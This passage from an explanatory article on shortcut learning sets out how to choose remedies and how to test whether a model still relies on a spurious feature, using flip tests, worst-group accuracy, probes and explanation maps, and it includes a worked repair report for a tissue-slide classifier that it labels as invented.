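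K is high if reweighting the groups makes the model much better at explaining the worst group in the test data. It is 2.39 for hair colour, 1.32 for the birds and −0.47 for NICO++, where the shortcut is apparently not the main difficulty. Bell and colleagues suggest calculating K for one's own data, finding the benchmark with the closest value and using the method that worked best on it.

The evidence for choosing a method by finding the most similar benchmark is weak. Across the eight test datasets, the methods chosen this way had an average worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 71.5% for always using Group DRO and 72.3% for always resampling the groups. Computing K also requires group labels and enough test images in the worst group. Resampling is therefore a better default.

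### Which remedy to try first

The origin of the shortcut narrows the choice:

| Origin | Try first | Main cost | If that is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark left by equipment or processing | Remove it from every input, if it comes away cleanly | Any core information it covers | Balance the groups, or add copies with the mark changed |
| Cases missing from the data | Collect them, or reweight if there are already some | A long search for rare cases | Generate them and have an expert check the labels |
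| Wrong labels | Correct the labels | Expert time | Train with an unaffected group and hide group membership |
| Outcomes changed by treatment | Edit or constrain a readable model | A worse score on records with the same distortion | Collect outcomes under ordinary care |
| Real relationship that will not hold in use | Balance the groups | Accuracy wherever the relationship still holds | Add counterexamples |

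The next question is what the developer has to work with:

| Available | Try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the source | Change the recording, labelling or collection | Staff time and delay |
| Group labels and dozens of minority examples | Resample the groups, or refit the last layer on held-out data | Some average accuracy, and often more false alarms |
| Group labels and only a handful of minority examples | P-ClArC | Little computing, but often only a partial repair |
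| A good generator and an expert | CFKD | Thousands of judgements and heavy computing |
| Expert knowledge and tabular data | An additive model with edited curves | Time to inspect every curve |
| None of these | Balance the classes and select by worst-class accuracy | Possibly little or no gain |

"Dozens" is a rough threshold that is based mainly on the bird photographs and assumes a pretrained network. Starting with a pretrained network makes sense for images and text whatever the remedy, though pretraining can introduce its own shortcuts.

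Some remedies work better together. Generated counterexamples can fill an empty group, and resampling can then even out the group sizes. Müller and Berens found that balancing the groups made one penalty, meant to separate out the shortcut, far more effective. But Schrouff and colleagues advise against combining the two when the input influences the label, as with the product reviews. Delzer and Bender suggest using Group DRO when fine-tuning a network after P-ClArC, since both need the same labels, but they have not tested this.

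Retraining on the original data can undo a repair, as happened when the bird classifier replaced its deleted concepts. For a similar reason, editing a curve after training is safer than constraining a single input during training.

For the tissue slides, a sensible first attempt would be to use a pretrained pathology model and add a recoloured copy of every slide to the training data, which balances the groups without a generative model. A pathologist should check a sample of the copies. The pneumonia project needs a different repair because its problem is in the outcomes. An additive model with physician-edited curves is the best starting point there, and data on asthmatics who received ordinary care would help more than any further adjustment to the model.

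## Testing whether the shortcut is gone

Before any repair, Delzer and Bender's tissue network scored 99.0% on validation images that carried the shortcut and 55.3% on test images divided equally among the four groups. Ordinary validation accuracy therefore shows very little about whether a repair has worked.

There are six better kinds of evidence. For a claim about one named feature, they are, from strongest to weakest, a property that holds by construction, a flip test, worst-group accuracy on held-out data, performance at a new site, a probe of the internal representation and an explanation map. Performance at a new site matters more for shortcuts that nobody has named, because a drop there can expose a feature that no one thought to test.

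### Properties that hold by construction

Deleting the asthma column guarantees that the model cannot use it, even for patients unlike any in the data. No test can show this for every such patient. The developer only has to check that the software in use leaves the column out.

The shortcut can survive because the repair may guarantee less than it appears to. Greyscale conversion, for example, usually replaces a pixel's red, green and blue values with 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. A pink pixel of (230, 150, 190) becomes a grey of 178, and a purple pixel of (150, 100, 190) becomes 125. If one hospital's slides are pink and another's are purple, the conversion removes the hue but leaves the pink slides lighter, so a network can still tell the hospitals apart by brightness.

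### Flip tests

A flip test changes only the shortcut feature and counts how often the prediction changes. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses a version for marks such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. The test adds the tag to images that lack it and that the model does not already assign to the class associated with the tag, then measures the share that switches to that class. A model counts as reliant on the tag if the share is above 0.85 and as normal if it is below 0.1. The 0.1 limit suits an experiment that needs two clearly different sets of models, but it is too lax for repairing a medical model, since a tag could still change the answer for almost one patient in ten.

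If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299, that is 0.0495. Seeing no flips in 299 pairs therefore supports a flip rate below 1% at 95% confidence. If one pair flips, the same claim needs 473 pairs in total.

The pairs must be independent, so ten slides from one patient do not count as ten pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava's 55 accepted edits for the cue words "always" and "never" came from only 27 original examples. They calculated that a test with 27 pairs had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they measured.

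A model can pass a flip test and still rely on the feature. Suppose that tissue moves the score by 3 towards the correct diagnosis, colour moves it by 2 in either direction, and the model predicts cancer when the total is above zero. The model is right in all four groups, and changing the colour never flips its prediction. But if a third hospital's stronger pink cast moves the score by 4 towards "healthy", every cancer slide there scores −1, so the model misses it. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how far the score moves, even if the prediction stays the same.

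Flips can also be concentrated in a few cases. If a model uses colour only for the hardest 5% of slides and flips on 20% of those, its overall flip rate is just 1%. A developer should therefore report flips separately for each diagnosis and for difficult cases. Accuracy also matters, because a model that labels every slide healthy never flips.

### Why test edits must differ from training edits

Suppose a developer trains on recoloured copies of the slides, and the recolouring program leaves faint traces. The network could learn to use tissue when it detects those traces and colour when it doesn't. The developer then runs a flip test with the same program. For a purple cancer slide, the network predicts cancer from the original's colour and from the copy's tissue, so its prediction doesn't change. The prediction changes only for the minority slides, which make up 2% of the original data.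 The network passes 98% of the test but would still miss every real pink cancer slide.

Using a different recolouring program would make this failure more likely to be noticed. Real pairs are better still, such as two neighbouring sections of the same tissue prepared at different hospitals. Edits can introduce their own patterns, which is one reason Ravuru and Srivastava kept their edits out of training.

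Someone also has to check the test edits by hand. A reviewer examined 100 of Ravuru and Srivastava's accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the correct label and 98 removed the intended cue. If 6% of edits change the correct answer, a perfect classifier should change its prediction on about 6% of the pairs, so the test cannot confirm a flip rate below 1% until someone removes those edits. Image generators have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues chose the most separable controls in their generator, which have a disentanglement score of 0.75, but they acknowledge that changing one feature can still slightly alter others.

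### Worst-group accuracy and sample size

Worst-group accuracy measures how accurate the model is for the patients whom the shortcut harmed. It can be high even when the model still uses the shortcut, as in the example with scores of 3 and 2, or when another shortcut gives the right answer within the group.

Small groups make it very imprecise:

| Independent examples | 95% range if about half are correct | Highest flip rate consistent with no flips |
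|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1–99% | 78% |
| 8 | 16–84% | 31% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 3.0% |
| 165 | 42–58% | 1.8% |
| 299 | 44–56% | 1.0% |
| 1,700 | 48–52% | 0.2% |

The smallest group in Delzer and Bender's hair-colour test has 165 photographs, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points at 50% accuracy. On the version with two minority groups, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 39.4%, a difference of two photographs.

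Two validation images per minority group are too few for choosing between models, because the score for each group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that guesses in both minority groups has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four images right. If a developer tries 20 such models, and their guesses are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 72%. Even a model with 90% accuracy in both groups would get all four right only 66% of the time.

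Delzer and Bender ran into this problem with P-ClArC, which projects the shortcut out of the representation, on the hair-colour data with one minority group. Applying the projection at layer 1 worked best on the validation images, but layer 6 was best on the test images. For another method, RR-ClArC, the validation scores of the 20 versions that scored best on the follicle validation data had no meaningful relationship to their test scores when the group labels came from clustering.

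### Performance at a new site

A correlation that held at the old hospitals may not hold at a new one, even if nobody knew about it, but it may also persist. If the new hospital is another screening centre with pink slides, and 2% of its slides show cancer, a model that uses only colour will score 98% there. The developer should find out how the new site's patients and equipment differ from those at the old sites before treating a good score as evidence that the shortcut is gone.

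A poor score is hard to interpret too, because the new patients may be harder to diagnose. New sites also tend to supply few positive cases. Zech and colleagues' Indiana data had 39, and if a model detected about 80% of them, the estimated detection rate would have a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points.

### Probes of the internal representation

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the shortcut feature from the model's internal representation. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it.

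A probe's success may not show that the representation contains the feature. Suppose a network's representation records only whether a tissue slide shows cancer. If colour matches diagnosis in 98% of slides, a probe for colour could be 98% accurate by predicting "purple" for cancer and "pink" for healthy tissue. The developer should therefore test the probe separately within each diagnosis, where knowing the diagnosis doesn't help predict colour. Kumar and colleagues showed that a probe may use such correlated features even when the feature it is meant to detect would be enough.

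A probe can also fail to detect a shortcut that the model still uses. Kumar and colleagues describe a network trained to predict professions while keeping a probe from detecting gender. The network reduces its representation to a single number that mixes profession and gender. The probe's accuracy on gender is 50%, no better than chance, but the profession classifier still uses gender. Training produces this mixture because it separates the professions by a wider margin.

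Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, show that a probe's accuracy can reveal little about a model's behaviour. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, then measured how accurately a linear probe could predict a patient's age and how much the networks' error rates varied with age. Among networks from which the probe could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years on average, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on age-balanced data and by 47% for those trained on data in which age and diagnosis were strongly related.

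Their alternative, called ShorT, changes how much the network encodes the attribute and checks whether its behaviour changes too:

1. Add a second output that predicts age, and adjust its influence on training so that the shared representation encodes age more or less strongly.
2. Train many versions, here 25 settings with five runs each.
3. Test whether the versions that encode more age information also have more unequal error rates across ages.

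On the data with a strong age relationship, the rank correlation between the probe's error and the inequality was −0.67, so networks from which the probe predicted age less accurately tended to treat ages more equally. On the balanced data, the correlation was 0.12 and not significant.

ShorT is weaker as evidence that a shortcut is absent. On the original X-rays, the correlation was −0.22 (p = 0.016), and Brown and colleagues concluded that there was a shortcut. For a model that recognises acne, it was −0.18 (p = 0.075), and they found no clear sign of one. The two correlations are almost the same, so the acne result does little to rule out a shortcut. Brown and colleagues also warn that the method can be misleading when subgroups are small.

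The later *ShortKit-ML* combines probing, fairness evaluation and other tests for medical images. It notes that directions representing a bias may remain after a repair by projection.

### Explanation maps

Explanation maps include the heatmaps that SpRAy clusters. Delzer and Bender point out that a few sensible-looking maps are weak evidence that the shortcut is gone, because those images may not contain the shortcut feature. A colour cast is also hard to see on any map.

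Maps can also highlight a feature that the model ignores. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For dog photographs and a simple gradient method, the similarity (where 1 means identical) was 0.71 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that did not. When the shortcut was a blurred background, all the map methods did poorly at revealing it, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

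They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Among participants who had not heard about possible shortcuts, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. Participants who saw maps gave a sound model a median of 4, so the maps may have raised some doubt about the faulty model, but not enough for people to reject it. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, knew about the possible shortcuts and saw scores for how strongly the model responded to named concepts.

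*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Even so, an explanation map is better suited to suggesting features for a flip test than to confirming that a repaired model is free of shortcuts.

### Proxies, other shortcuts and further training

A flip test shows only whether the model relies on the features the test changes. Once a developer has deleted the asthma column, a test that flips asthma will pass automatically, even if the network still lowers the predicted risk for patients who wheeze. A more useful test would also change the wheezing and any other recorded signs of asthma, and compare the scores with a physician's judgement.

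Each known shortcut needs its own test, because repairing one can make another more harmful, as happened with the city-car classifier. The developer should also test the shortcuts in combination, but a combined test can miss effects that cancel out. If the pink hospital's colour lowers a score by 2 and its sharpness raises it by 2, changing both together shows no effect, even though the model will fail at a hospital that has only one of them.

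Further training can undo a repair, so the developer has to repeat the tests after any update. For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender keep the layers before the projection frozen. If those layers kept training, they could encode the shortcut in a new direction that the projection doesn't remove. A feature that has disappeared from the output may also come back. Samanta and colleagues partly restored one by resetting a single constant.

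Testing many versions of a model makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. A model with a true flip rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of showing no flips in 299 pairs. If a developer tests 20 versions with that flip rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The developer can keep a fresh set of pairs for the final version, or require every version to show no flips in about 600 pairs.

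### A worked repair report

This report on the tissue classifier is invented, including all its numbers.

1. **Target.** Before the repair, the pathologists and developers agree that the hospital's colour cast should have no effect on the diagnosis.
2. **Test data.** The two hospitals prepare neighbouring tissue sections from 700 new patients, half of them with cancer, so that each patient has a pink slide and a purple one. A pathologist confirms that both show the same diagnosis. The team divides the patients into two sets of 350 and also collects ordinary slides, including 165 for each minority group.
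3. **First repair.** The team trains a pretrained pathology network on the original slides and a recoloured copy of each.
4. **First test.** On the first 350 patients, the team compares the real pairs, then uses different editing software to change colour and sharpness separately. Colour now has almost no effect, but sharpness changes 13 diagnoses.
5. **Second repair.** The team varies the sharpness of the training slides at random and retrains.
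6. **Final test.** The team tests the new network once on the second 350 patients, then on the ordinary slides and on slides from a third hospital.

| Test | Original network | First repair | Final network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis changes between real pairs | 315 of 350 | 12 of 350 | 0 of 350 |
| Diagnosis changes with colour alone | 309 of 350 | 1 of 350 | 0 of 350 |
| Diagnosis changes with sharpness alone | 3 of 350 | 13 of 350 | 2 of 350 |
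| Accuracy, pink cancer slides | 9% | – | 84% |
| Accuracy, purple healthy slides | 12% | – | 91% |
| Accuracy on the original mix of patients | 98% | – | 93% |
| Cancers found at the third hospital | 61% | – | 81% |

With no flips in 350 real pairs, the team can be 95% confident that the flip rate is below 0.9%. For the 175 patients with cancer, the limit is 1.7%. For sharpness, where there were two flips, the limit is 1.8%, so the team can't claim that sharpness changes fewer than 1% of diagnoses.

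The final network is right on 84% of pink cancer slides, give or take about 6 points, and 94% of purple ones. The real pairs suggest that colour is not the main reason for this gap. A more likely reason is that the screening hospital's tumours are smaller.

Among 800 patients like those in the training data, the repair raises the number of errors from about 16 to about 53, and nearly all of the 53 are in the two majority groups. The hospitals accept the extra errors because the original network missed almost every cancer at the screening hospital.

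The team concludes that, for patients like those tested, changing the hospital preparation alters fewer than 1% of the network's diagnoses. It does not claim this for the third hospital, where the network still misses 19% of cancers for reasons the team has not identified. A probe can still identify the hospital among cases with the same diagnosis, so the team will repeat the tests after any retraining, including a refit of the last layer.

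### What each remedy allows a developer to claim

The claims below assume that the evidence in the third column is favorable. A flip test can add support for most of these remedies, but only for the features it changes.

| Remedy | Strongest claim | Evidence needed | Claim it never supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting an input | Changing that input alone never changes the score | A check of the software in use | No proxy carries the shortcut |
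| Training with the feature, then averaging over it | People who differ only in the recorded feature get the same score | A check that everyone gets the same averaging weights | The other inputs are free of bias |
| Concept erasure | Linear predictors can barely detect the feature at that layer | A linear probe on new data, overall and within each label | The model contains no trace of the feature |
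| Correcting labels or outcomes | The known error no longer distorts the training data | Expert review of a new sample, or outcomes under ordinary care | All the remaining data are correct |
| Balancing groups, Group DRO or last-layer retraining | Accuracy in every named group exceeds a stated level on similar data | Hundreds of new examples per group | Groups that nobody defined are safe |
| Adding counterexamples | The named feature changes fewer than 1% of predictions on similar data | No flips in at least 299 independent pairs, made differently from the training edits | The model uses no other shortcut |
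| Monotonic constraint or edited curve | The score never moves the wrong way as that input changes, all else equal | A check of every term that contains the input | The predicted risk is correct |
| Penalising the response to a feature | The feature has little effect on scores for similar data | Flip rates and score changes on new pairs | The model cannot respond to the feature |
| Repairing a reward model | A language model trained with it shows less of the named bias, with no measured loss of quality | New answers from the trained language model, with tests for other biases | Every language model trained with it will behave well |
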